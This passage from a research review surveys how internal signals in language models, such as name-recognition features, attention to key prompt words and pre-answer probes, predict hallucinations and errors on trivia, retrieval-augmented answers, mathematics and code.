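Since the features came from base models, Ferrando and colleagues could ask what they do in the chat versions, which have had training in declining questions they cannot answer. They put 100 questions about unknown names to Gemma 2 2B and changed the hidden state at the last token of the name and at the tokens that follow the question:

x(new) = x + α·d

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength, which they chose on separate data as 400 to 550.

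Adding the unknown-name direction raised the share of declined questions to nearly 100% for players, films, cities and songs. Adding the known-name direction lowered the share slightly and led the model to make up an answer about Wilson Brown, the invented player it otherwise declined to discuss. The researchers used random features as the comparison. They also adjusted the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unknown-name direction, and the model then declined far less often.

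Steering had weaker effects in larger models. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar but less pronounced pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the unknown-name direction made the model decline to answer more often, but the known-name direction didn't make it decline less often.

The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, which had not been trained to decline questions. The researchers take this as a sign that chat training connected an existing recognition signal to this new behaviour. Anthropic researchers later traced a related circuit in Claude, in which "known answer" features suppress a default tendency to decline.

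The researchers also studied how the features might affect recall. In Gemma 2 2B, two attention heads in layers 18 and 20 carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they bring up words such as "Clippers" and "NBA". Both heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even for famous names, and steering with the known-name direction increased it for obscure ones. So later layers may read less from a name that the model does not recognise. This would fit evidence from other work that attention to key words in the prompt predicts errors.

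The effect on attention also varies by model. Ferrando and colleagues compared each direction with ten random features. The known-name direction raised attention significantly more than the random features in all 10 comparisons for each Gemma model and in 7 of 10 for Llama. The unknown-name direction lowered attention significantly more than the random features in 9 of 10 comparisons for Gemma 2 2B and all 10 for Llama, but in only 1 of 10 for Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-name feature did so in 9 of 10.

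When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly.

### A separate feature for coming errors

The recognition features respond to the name, before the model has read the rest of the question. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict a wrong answer once the model has read everything. They used Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, and read the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn. They removed the questions that the model declined, which left only right answers and errors. For each feature they then measured how far apart its average activations on the two groups were, relative to the spread within them:

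t = (mean on right answers − mean on errors) / √(s²(right)/n(right) + s²(error)/n(error))

where s² is the variance of the activations and n the number of answers in each group. As before, they kept features that worked across types of name. Players dropped out, because the model declined almost every question about them.

The best feature predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text it fires on phrases about missing information, such as a fire whose cause "remains under investigation" or a patient whose condition nobody disclosed. It is probably a general feature for things unknown or unstated that is also more active before wrong answers. Its AUROC matches the weakest of the trivia results that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained with whole hidden states. It is clearly lower than the scores on recognition tests, so predicting an error is harder than noticing an unfamiliar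 name.

### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The sorting rule in the Gemma study hides much of that difficulty, because it discarded names for which the model gave only one right answer and counted a name as known if the model gave at least two, however many other facts it got wrong. Such partial knowledge is common. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, built a similar collection of players, films, cities and songs and found that Gemma 2 2B recalled some facts and missed others for 1,865 of 3,669 names, about half.

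Tamoyan and colleagues therefore trained probes on single facts, such as who directed a given film, reading the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The AUROC was about 0.90 for both Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and about 0.85 for Pythia models of 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. But their labels left out a middle group too. A fact counted as known if most of the right answer's tokens ranked among the model's 500 most probable ones, and as forgotten if most fell in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. The model would not normally give a right answer ranked 300th, so these AUROCs probably overstate how well the probes would predict actual mistakes.

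The clearest separation between recognition and knowledge comes from Bielik, a Polish model family. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) asked four Bielik models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters who or what a name referred to. The names were famous, real but obscure, or invented, with 42 of each among athletes, cities, writers and musicians. At every size, a linear probe separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 or more. A simple measure of how concentrated a layer's activity is, which needs no training, separated famous names from real but obscure ones at 0.96 or more, so the signal does not depend on invented names looking odd.

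The familiarity signal was already near its ceiling in the smallest model, but the answers were far less reliable and improved with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five of its sampled answers. The counts were 2 for the 4.5-billion model, 10 for the 7-billion model and 19 for the 11-billion model. This marking was strict, and some answers failed only because they were cut off at the length limit. A more lenient judge, which accepted answers with the key facts right, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly but invented an achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won.

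Separating right answers from wrong ones was much harder among the famous athletes alone. The best result was an AUROC of 0.93 for a probe on the largest model, but Brzezinka calls it only suggestive because results were inconsistent across other models and marking rules. The models also did not act on the signal. They declined to answer only twice in 2,520 sampled responses about athletes, although two thirds of those responses were about obscure or invented people.

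Base models show the same gap. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, tested Pythia models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models' training text is public, so they could check on a sample that the real names appeared in it and the invented ones almost never did. In models of more than 2 billion parameters, probes at the last token of the name distinguished real names from invented ones with an AUROC above 0.90. A careful speaker who is unsure where a cyclist was born might say "in his home country". Yet the Pythia models strongly preferred a specific place whether or not the name was real, even when correct general answers were available. Base models have not been trained to hold back, so this shows that a recognition signal does not produce caution by itself.

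The only evidence for models of late 2026 is behavioural. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of invented names, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 5%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also matched 66% of near-miss versions of a famous name to the real person, though that may often be a sensible reading of a misspelling. False recognition is still common in some current models, but these figures can't show whether their hidden states separate real names from invented ones better than their answers do.

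### Does the recognition signal drive the behaviour?

Attempts to reproduce the steering effect have had mixed results. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) found directions tied to made-up facts about unknown names, and adding them changed how models behaved with little other disruption. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) tested a different feature, at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, that fires on unrecognised names. Amplifying it up to 50 times did not make the model decline to answer more often. The direction separating real from invented names was also nearly perpendicular to one that promotes declining. The study is small, with 50 invented names in the main set, many of them obviously invented ("Norlandia"), and the researchers chose the declining direction by hand from words like "No" and "cannot".

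Che and Li suggest that the size of the steering vectors explains such differences. In the original study, the vectors were about twice as long as the hidden state they were added to. A change that large may set off computations that the feature never triggers in normal use.

They first repeated the original experiment on 400 questions about unknown names, using a steering strength at the lower end of the published range. The share of questions that Gemma 2 2B declined rose from 33% to 79%, so the steering effect is real. Next they set the unknown-name feature, at the name's last token only, to a value near the highest it reaches on ordinary text. The share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Setting the feature to the value it reaches under steering, which is higher than any it reached without intervention, raised the share by 12 points.

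A second experiment used pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. The researchers copied a feature's value from the unknown-name prompt into the known-name prompt and measured how much of the natural difference in declining came with it:

share carried = (rate after copying − rate before) / (rate for unknown names − rate for known names)

Suppose a model declines 10% of questions about known names and 40% about unknown ones, and copying the unknown-name value into known-name prompts raises the first figure to 25%. The share carried is then 15/30, or 0.5. The researchers also copied the known-name value into unknown-name prompts to see how much of the difference disappeared. Besides the two published features, they tested a direction computed as the average difference between known and unknown names, which can combine information from many features.

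| What they copied | Model | Difference carried over | Difference removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-name feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Average direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

None of the single features had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. The average direction had much larger effects, which differed by model. Removing it from Gemma 2 2B eliminated most of the difference in declining, so that model appears to depend on recognition at the name. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it in was almost enough to make the model treat a known name as unknown, but removing it changed little. Che and Li suggest that later parts of the model may make up for the missing information.

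The weak result for removing a single feature is consistent with the earlier finding that Gemma declined far less after the weight change, because that change blocked the unknown-name direction at every layer and token, whereas Che and Li edited one layer at one token. In their own comparison, which used a direction that controls refusals of instructions, an edit at one place lowered refusals by 6 points, while blocking the direction everywhere lowered them by 45.

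The known-name feature also failed to explain why Gemma 2 2B answers more accurately when a question uses the usual name for its subject. For example, the model answers questions about a video game better under the name *Battlefield Play4Free* than under the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the usual name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole hidden state at the name from one prompt to the other recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature's value recovered none of it.

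## What does attention to key words in the prompt reveal about a coming error?

Attention carries what a model recalls about a name to the last prompt token, where the answer begins. If that token attends only weakly to the name and the other key words in the question, the answer is more likely to be wrong. In Llama 2 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, a classifier that uses only these attention weights predicts errors about as well as the probability the model assigns to its finished answer. Attention also helps to show whether an answer is based on documents in the prompt, but most detectors that use it this way work only after the model has started writing.

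### A factual question as a set of constraints

*Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) treats a factual question as a set of constraints, which are conditions the answer must meet. Each constraint consists of the prompt words that name it, called constraint tokens, and a check that returns 1 if the answer meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is wrong if any check returns 0.

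One of their prompts asks for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939. The constraint tokens are his name and the years. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, published in 1940, meets the author constraint but not the date constraint. A question about the year Michael Jordan was born has only one constraint, his name.

The researchers found that Llama 2 models were right more often about well-known basketball players than about obscure ones. The models also did worse when few answers could meet the prompt's conditions, such as when it asked for a word with a given first and last letter and English has few such words.

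### The SAT Probe

Every layer of a model contains several attention heads, which work side by side. When a head updates the last prompt token, it gives each token in the prompt a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. What it copies from a constraint token c is

contribution(c) = A(ℓ, h, c) · value(c)

where A(ℓ, h, c) is the weight that head h in layer ℓ gives to c, and value(c) is a vector that the head computes from the hidden state of c. If a constraint has several tokens, the researchers take the largest weight among them. The last token of a name is often the most important, but not always. For the player Kelly Oubre Jr., most of the attention went to "Oubre" and very little to "Jr."

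The first test used questions about the birth years of basketball players. Accuracy rose with the total size of the attention contributions from the player's name. On questions that a larger Llama 2 model got right and a smaller one got wrong, the larger model tended to attend relatively more to the name. The attention weights also predicted how well known a player was, measured by the number of site links on the player's page in the database Wikidata. The rank correlation was at least 0.65 at all three model sizes, so attention probably reflects, in part, familiarity with the name.

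The SAT Probe (short for "constraint satisfaction probe") turns the weights into a prediction. For constraint k it collects the weight from every head in every layer into one list, Aₖ, and fits a logistic regression:

pₖ = σ(w·Aₖ + b)

Here pₖ is the estimated chance that the answer will meet constraint k. The list has 1,024 entries for the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, and 5,120 for the 70-billion one. The chance that the answer meets all K constraints is the product:

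p(all) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K

Suppose the probe gives the answer to the Hemingway question a 0.9 chance of meeting the author condition and a 0.4 chance of meeting the date condition. If the two are independent, the chance of a fully correct answer is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.4. The date is more likely to be wrong, so a user could check only the date.

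### How well attention predicts errors

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the probe on ten sets of questions with more than 40,000 prompts in total. Seven sets had one constraint per question, and the other three had two. The researchers compared the probe with output probability and with a classifier that combined both. The table gives the AUROC of each for the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Question | Attention | Output probability | Both |
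|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a basketball player | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Founding year of a football team | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Director of a film | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Performer of a song | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Person's mother tongue | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Person's citizenship | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Location of a headquarters | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Book by a given author from a given period | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
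| Nobel winner born in a given city | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Word with a given first and last letter | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The researchers judge attention comparable to output probability but marginally worse as a predictor of errors. Output probability did better at all three model sizes on the four sets at the top of the table, which contain about 85% of the prompts. Attention did better mostly on the smaller sets. Across the ten sets and three models, the classifier combining both signals was best or joint best in 26 of 30 cases, so attention provides some information that output probability doesn't. Attention is also available earlier, because the model has to write its answer before anyone can compute its probability.

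The 70-billion-parameter model was wrong on 34% of the questions about the players' birth years. It was wrong on 73% of the fifth with the lowest probe scores and 6% of the fifth with the highest. Output probability separated the questions more sharply, with error rates of 88% and 1% in the corresponding fifths.

A fairer test of the probe is whether it predicts errors better than popularity alone. It did on all four sets that had a popularity measure, but on football teams in the largest model its AUROC was 0.77 against 0.76 for popularity. When the researchers trained one probe on a mixture of all seven single-constraint sets, its AUROC on football teams in that model fell to 0.71, below popularity alone. Every kind of question in that test also appeared in the training data, so the test doesn't show whether a probe would work on a new kind.

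Some constraints were predicted better than others. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.93 for whether a word would start with the right letter and 0.61 for whether it would end with the right one. Output probability cannot predict each constraint separately, because it gives one number for the whole answer.

In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, attention weights from the lower half of the layers predicted errors just as well, on average, as weights from all the layers. A system could stop halfway through the layers and save about half of the computing time on questions the model would get wrong. In the 70-billion-parameter model, stopping halfway made the predictions slightly worse.

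### What the weights leave out

The SAT Probe needs someone to mark the constraint tokens beforehand. This was easy in these experiments because the researchers wrote the prompts from templates. It is harder in ordinary text, because the words a person would mark may differ from the ones the model uses. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a passage that gives "World Serpent" as another name for the Norse mythical creature Jörmungandr. The human annotation marks "World Serpent" as the subject, but Llama 3.1 8B attends mainly to "Jörmungandr".

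Many of the prompts also supplied the opening of the answer, such as "The player was born in", so the model's next token was likely to contain the fact. A chat model that writes its own opening may not reach the fact until several words later, which could make the last prompt token less informative.

Some errors occur despite strong attention to the constraints. Cheang and colleagues found this pattern in LLaMA-3-8B for false answers built on a learned association. An attention weight describes how much a head copies from a token but not what it copies, so a head can attend strongly to "Hemingway" and still copy the wrong decade. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the content of the attention patterns opaque. They also did not intervene on attention, so their results show only a correlation.

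Other work hints that attention to key words plays a causal role in errors. Ferrando and colleagues lowered attention to famous names in Gemma 2 2B by steering the model towards "unknown name". *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) linked false answers after training on new facts to changes in attention to people's names. In the 28-layer model it examined, this attention is strongest in layers 12 to 24. It proposes adding some already known facts late in training to restore the earlier attention pattern.

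### Lookback Lens: the document or the model's own words

The questions so far test a model's recall. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, and the model should answer from them. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) applied the same measure of attention contributions to factual questions with supplied text. Here an answer can also fail by departing from a correct document, which Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, call a contextual hallucination. They suggest that such errors depend on how much the model attends to the document and how much to the words it has already written.

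For each attention head, they compute a lookback ratio at every answer token:

ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

A(context) is the average attention weight on the tokens of the supplied text, and A(new) is the average weight on the answer tokens written so far. If a head gives each context token 0.003 on average and each new token 0.001, its ratio, A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)), is 0.75. Swapping the weights gives 0.25. The detector, Lookback Lens, averages each head's ratios over a stretch of the answer and feeds these averages into a logistic regression. The ratio is undefined before the first answer token because there are no new tokens to compare with.

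The researchers trained Lookback Lens on Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to 2,655 questions with supplied passages and on 1,000 news summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts, and its marks agreed with human judgement 97% of the time in a check of 70 summaries. The table compares Lookback Lens with a classifier on the hidden states of Llama's 28th layer, both trained on question answering.

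| What the detector had to judge | Lookback Lens | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, question answering | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Marked passages, summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Windows of eight tokens, question answering | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Windows of eight tokens, summaries | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The windows are the more realistic test, since nobody marks the suspicious passages in advance. On them, hidden states did much better than attention ratios on the task they were trained on, but worse on the new task. Attention ratios seem to depend less on the task, but with an AUROC of 0.66 they still predict errors only weakly. Chuang and colleagues also used the attention-based detector to choose among eight sampled continuations at each step, which raised the share of faithful summaries on a different news collection from 49.0% to 58.6%.

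In some heads, relatively more attention to the document predicted a faithful answer, while in others relatively less did. The detector needed both kinds of head, perhaps because some keep the answer tied to the source while others keep it consistent with itself. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) gives an example that fits this explanation. In one answer, a head attended strongly to the preceding token while the words were right, but this attention dropped sharply at "falcon", where the correct answer was "gloves and dagger". Averaging over all heads hid the drop.

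Two studies support the general idea. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) traced parts of answers back to the text that influenced them. Compared with supported parts, unsupported parts drew more on what the model had just written and less on the supplied text. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) ran finished texts through seven open models and computed 18 kinds of signal from each run. Attention to the source document and the spread of that attention accounted for over 88% of total feature importance.

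The supplied text can also influence a token indirectly. Once the model has written "Paris" based on a document, the next words may depend on "Paris" and hardly on the document. A simple attention ratio could flag those words even though they are well supported. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) runs a model with and without the documents, compares its internal states at each answer token, and tracks how information from the documents passes through earlier tokens. In tests with three models, each of these steps improved detection.

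### ReDeEP: reading and recall as separate scores

A model can attend to the right passage and still write something else, because it also recalls facts from its weights. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang et al., 2024) measures the model's use of the passage separately from its use of memory.

The external context score measures how closely an answer token resembles the context that an attention head attends to. For each head and answer token, it averages the last-layer hidden states of the 10% of context tokens the head attends to most, then compares that average with the answer token's hidden state.

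Their parametric knowledge score belongs to one MLP and one answer token. It converts the hidden state into word probabilities before and after the MLP and measures how much they change. A large change suggests that the MLP has added something from the model's own knowledge. The detector combines the two:

H(token) = α · Σ(parametric knowledge scores) − β · Σ(external context scores)

The sums run over the late MLPs and the heads whose scores correlate most with hallucination, and α and β are positive constants. The warning score is the average of H over the answer.

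In Llama 2 7B Chat, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher external context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to copy information from one token to another. The researchers conclude that the model more often loses the information these heads have retrieved than fails to attend to the right passage. To test causation, they disturbed the copying heads and amplified the late MLPs. Under each change, the model gave truthful answers a lower probability than when other heads or MLPs were changed in the same way.

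The researchers tested two versions of the detector, one scoring individual tokens and one scoring longer passages. On RAGTruth, a collection of human-labeled answers, the better version for each model had an AUROC of 0.75 for Llama 2 7B, 0.82 for Llama 2 13B and 0.75 for Llama 3 8B. The gain for Llama 2 7B was small, since the best competing method reached 0.73. On a second collection, Dolly, the corresponding figures were 0.79 and 0.71.

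Later tests were less favourable. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that ReDeEP needed new settings for each dataset and that simple linear classifiers on hidden states often matched or beat it. These detectors also carried over poorly even between similar sets of questions, so they may rely on cues specific to one task. ReDeEP also has to store every attention weight, and *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that the storage needed grows with the square of the text's length.

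Some researchers now compute such scores on a small model that reads another model's answer. In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on scores like ReDeEP's from Qwen3-0.6B, a 600-million-parameter model, and applied it to answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. This lets outsiders check models whose internals they can't access, but it measures how the small model processes a finished text, not what happened inside the model that wrote it.

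### One attention detector for many models

Heads with the same number behave differently in different models, so a detector trained on one model's heads is of little use on another's. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, the ratios at matching positions had a correlation of only 0.04. Chuang and colleagues had transferred their detector from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 13B with some success, but the two models belong to the same family, and the researchers first fitted a mapping between their heads.

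LEMON is a neural network designed so that renumbering the heads within a layer does not change its output. It reads the attention weights and token probabilities as the model writes, and gives a score after each token. For each of six models, the researchers trained LEMON on the other five and tested it on that one. All six answered questions or wrote texts from supplied material. LEMON's average AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for output probability. Lookback Lens and hidden-state classifiers moved from other models were near chance, at 0.52 and 0.51. On factual questions that ten other models answered from memory, LEMON reached 0.68 and output probability 0.54. Each of those tests had at most 100 answers, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion parameters.

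### Which signals exist before the first answer token

The SAT Probe can be run before the model generates its first answer token, because it uses attention from the last prompt token. Lookback Lens, CORTEX, ReDeEP and LEMON's hallucination scores depend on answer tokens, so they can detect an error during or after generation but cannot predict one from the question and documents alone.

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowing Before Answering* that an earlier reading is possible when the prompt supplies documents. They tested whether a model's activations at the last prompt token distinguish sufficient, insufficient and contradictory documents. For each of 2,391 questions, they built three prompts with five documents each. One included the document with the answer, one left it out, and one included two copies of it that gave different answers. They replaced names with invented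 ones so that the models could not answer from memory.

A logistic regression on one layer's activations sorted prompts into the three classes with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models of 90 million to 32 billion parameters. Guessing gives 0.33, and a classifier that used only the words of the prompt reached 0.36. Most models did little better than guessing when told to decline or to report a conflict. An exception was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which writes out its reasoning first and reached 0.82 with the best instructions, the same as the logistic regression.

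The researchers also trained a classifier on seven attention statistics per layer, such as the share of attention on the most attended document and how evenly attention was spread. It usually performed worse than the classifier trained on hidden states. But seven statistics are only a coarse summary of a layer's attention, and a method that used each head separately, as the SAT Probe does, might do better.

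The test is artificial. Its contradictory prompts contain two nearly identical documents, so a probe might detect the repetition without comparing the answers. Accuracy also fell when the prompt held more documents and when the question came before them. But probes trained only on this material reached 0.84 to 0.92 on RAGTruth, whose texts are more natural, in four model families.

These probes evaluate the documents, not the coming answer, and a model with sufficient documents can still answer incorrectly. In the Lookback Lens experiments, Llama 2 7B Chat had the full article in its prompt, but about half of its summaries contained unsupported statements.

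## Does the signal hold for mathematics, code and long reasoning?

Probes can predict success on mathematics and code before a model writes anything, with AUROCs mostly between 0.65 and 0.9 in open models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Much of this predictive ability comes from recognising hard problems, and a classifier that sees only the problem's wording is sometimes nearly as good. On some tests the signal weakens when a model reasons for longer. It also poorly predicts which of several attempts at the same problem will fail.

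### Why these tasks are harder to predict

When a model answers a question about a birth year, much of the recall happens while it reads the question. With a competition problem, the model still has to do all the algebra after it reads the last prompt token. The hidden state at that token can reflect how hard the problem looks, but it can't record a slip that the model makes 300 words later.

Sampling adds to the difficulty. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so repeated attempts at one problem differ, and some may be right while others are wrong. The hidden state at the last prompt token is the same every time. A pre-answer probe therefore gives every attempt the same score, and the most it can predict is the share of attempts that succeed. This share is the success rate. For a question q and sampling settings π,

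s(π, q) = P(a sampled answer to q is right)

Researchers estimate a model's success rate on a question by drawing K answers and dividing the number of correct ones by K, so three correct answers out of five give 0.6. Kadavath and colleagues trained their P(IK) score to predict the same quantity. A small K makes the estimate noisy. If the true rate is 0.6, the standard deviation of the estimate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / K), which is about 0.22 for five answers and 0.07 for fifty. This noise limits any probe's measured performance.

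Many studies use a yes-or-no outcome instead. The outcome is whether the model is right when it always takes the most probable token, whether the most common of five answers is right (a majority vote), or whether at least one of five is right.

### Mathematics and reasoning effort

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 for three Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Classifiers that used only word frequencies reached 0.63 to 0.72. In one case, problem length in words predicted success better than the probe (0.73 against 0.68). Directions learned from trivia were almost useless on school word problems. These probes did better, probably because they were trained on mathematics problems.

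The researchers also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters and three levels of reasoning effort. At higher effort, it writes more before answering. The probe's average AUROC fell from 0.78 at low effort to 0.70 at medium and 0.64 at high, while the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. AUROC differed widely between tests. Each cell below gives the probe's AUROC and then the model's accuracy, both for the majority vote of five answers.

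| Test | Test problems | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 / 86.6% | 0.84 / 91.4% | 0.86 / 92.0% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 1,319 | 0.77 / 90.0% | 0.66 / 93.3% | 0.68 / 94.4% |
| AIME 2025 (olympiad qualifier) | 30 | 0.73 / 40.0% | 0.60 / 83.3% | 0.38 / 93.3% |
| AMC (school competition), not in the average | 2,975 | 0.79 / 60.3% | 0.74 / 77.8% | 0.69 / 83.7% |

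The signal did not fade on MATH. It fell most on AIME, but the model got 28 of 30 problems right there at high effort, so the figure of 0.38 is based on two wrong answers. The AMC result is much better evidence of fading, because it covers thousands of problems and the signal fell steadily.

### Why the signal fades

There is little support for Lugoloobi and colleagues' suggestion that longer reasoning may leave the signal in place but encode it non-linearly, so that a linear probe misses it. Their evidence is that a small neural network averaged 0.76 at high effort, against 0.64 for the linear probe, but all of that gain comes from the two AIME failures. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K. It was also worse at predicting success rates on AMC, where its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.11 with the measured rates, against 0.40 for the linear probe.

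A shortage of failures in the training data fits the AMC result better. The AMC training set had only 640 problems. If the model's error rates on them were similar to those in the table, the number of failures fell from roughly 250 at low effort to 100 at high effort. The MATH training set had 6,000 problems, which would still include about 480 failures at high effort, and the AUROC held up.

The remaining explanation is the computation a model does after reading the question. With more reasoning, a model solves many problems it would otherwise have predictably failed, and its remaining errors may depend more on how an attempt unfolds. The word-frequency classifier also got worse on AMC, from 0.69 to 0.63, so these errors may be harder to predict from the question by any method. But having too few failures to train on would also hurt that classifier.

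A comparison of Qwen2.5 7B variants does suggest that later computation weakens the signal. On MATH, the AUROC was 0.84 for the ordinary chat version and 0.74 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to write long reasoning. The long-reasoning version would have left about 500 training failures, slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, so a shortage of failures cannot explain its lower score. It is unclear why GPT-OSS-20B shows no such drop on the same problems. Training on equal numbers of failures at each effort level would help settle this.

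### Human difficulty and the model's own success

The AMC problems have difficulty ratings based on the results of students who took the competition. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained some probes to predict these ratings and others to predict the model's success rate. Across two Qwen models and the three effort levels of GPT-OSS-20B, the probes' rank correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' own success rates, where it was lowest at high effort.

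Part of this gap has simple causes. The words in a problem already predict its human rating fairly well (0.72 to 0.74). The ratings also draw on many students, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's success rates come from five attempts per problem, and at high effort many problems share the same near-perfect score. So the comparison does not show that the model encodes how hard a problem is for people more strongly than how hard it is for the model itself.

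At every effort level, the probes' estimates of how hard a problem was for GPT-OSS-20B predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, so the two kinds of difficulty differ. The length of the model's reasoning followed the human ratings, and it wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

### Code

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming tasks with automatic tests that each program either passes or fails. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted whether at least one of five programs would pass. For two Qwen coding models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, which solved about 15% of the tasks, the probes scored 0.91 and 0.90, compared with 0.86 and 0.84 for the word-frequency classifier. For the 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the word-frequency classifier scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe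 scored only 0.67 to 0.71, and the word-frequency classifier scored slightly lower.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* took its tasks from the same collection and used Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the first program would pass with an AUROC of 0.881. Longer prompts tend to describe harder tasks, so the study also removed the effect of length. For each entry of the hidden state, it fitted a straight line against the number of prompt tokens and kept what was left over:

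h′ⱼ = hⱼ − (aⱼ + bⱼ · length)

The probe still reached 0.842 on these adjusted states, far above the 0.657 for length alone.

The control is sound, but it removes only the linear effect of length, not the effects of wording or difficulty. Because the tasks range from easy to hard, a probe could do well by recognising the hard ones. The repair attempts support that reading. Qwen3-4B failed 266 of the 444 tasks at first and fixed only 20 of them in up to four more attempts, each of which included the previous code and its error message. Most of its failures were on tasks beyond its ability, which are the easiest failures to predict. The word classifiers on LiveCodeBench suggest that a text baseline might come close to 0.88 here too, although those experiments used other models and allowed five attempts.

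### Reading the hidden states during the reasoning

If many outcomes depend on later computation, a probe should predict them more accurately once the model has started reasoning. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal et al., 2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three sets of mathematics problems. Each set had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Before the first token, small neural networks reading the hidden state predicted success with 60.0% to 76.4% accuracy, compared with 53.5% to 69.1% for a text classifier based on BERT, an older language model.

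The researchers then applied the probes to the hidden state after each further tenth of the solution. For Llama on olympiad problems, probe accuracy was 76.4% before the solution began and 75.9% at its end. For Mistral on multiple-choice algebra problems, it was 64.7% before the solution began, 67.4% with a tenth of the text left, and 80.2% at the end. The jump came where the model stated its answer, so the probe was probably classifying a finished answer by then. The solutions were short, at most 512 tokens, and the models had no special training in reasoning.

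Reasoning models write much longer responses and often try several answers before settling on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each reasoning text at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which tend to mark a new approach, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash label the intermediate answer in each part as right or wrong. They then used probes on the last layer at the end of each part to predict whether its answer was right. The probes mostly had AUROCs above 0.7, and the highest was above 0.9, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME problems.

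They also read the hidden states before the intermediate answer, using an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a part, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower just before the end. The signal is present early on and strengthens most at the beginning and right before the answer.

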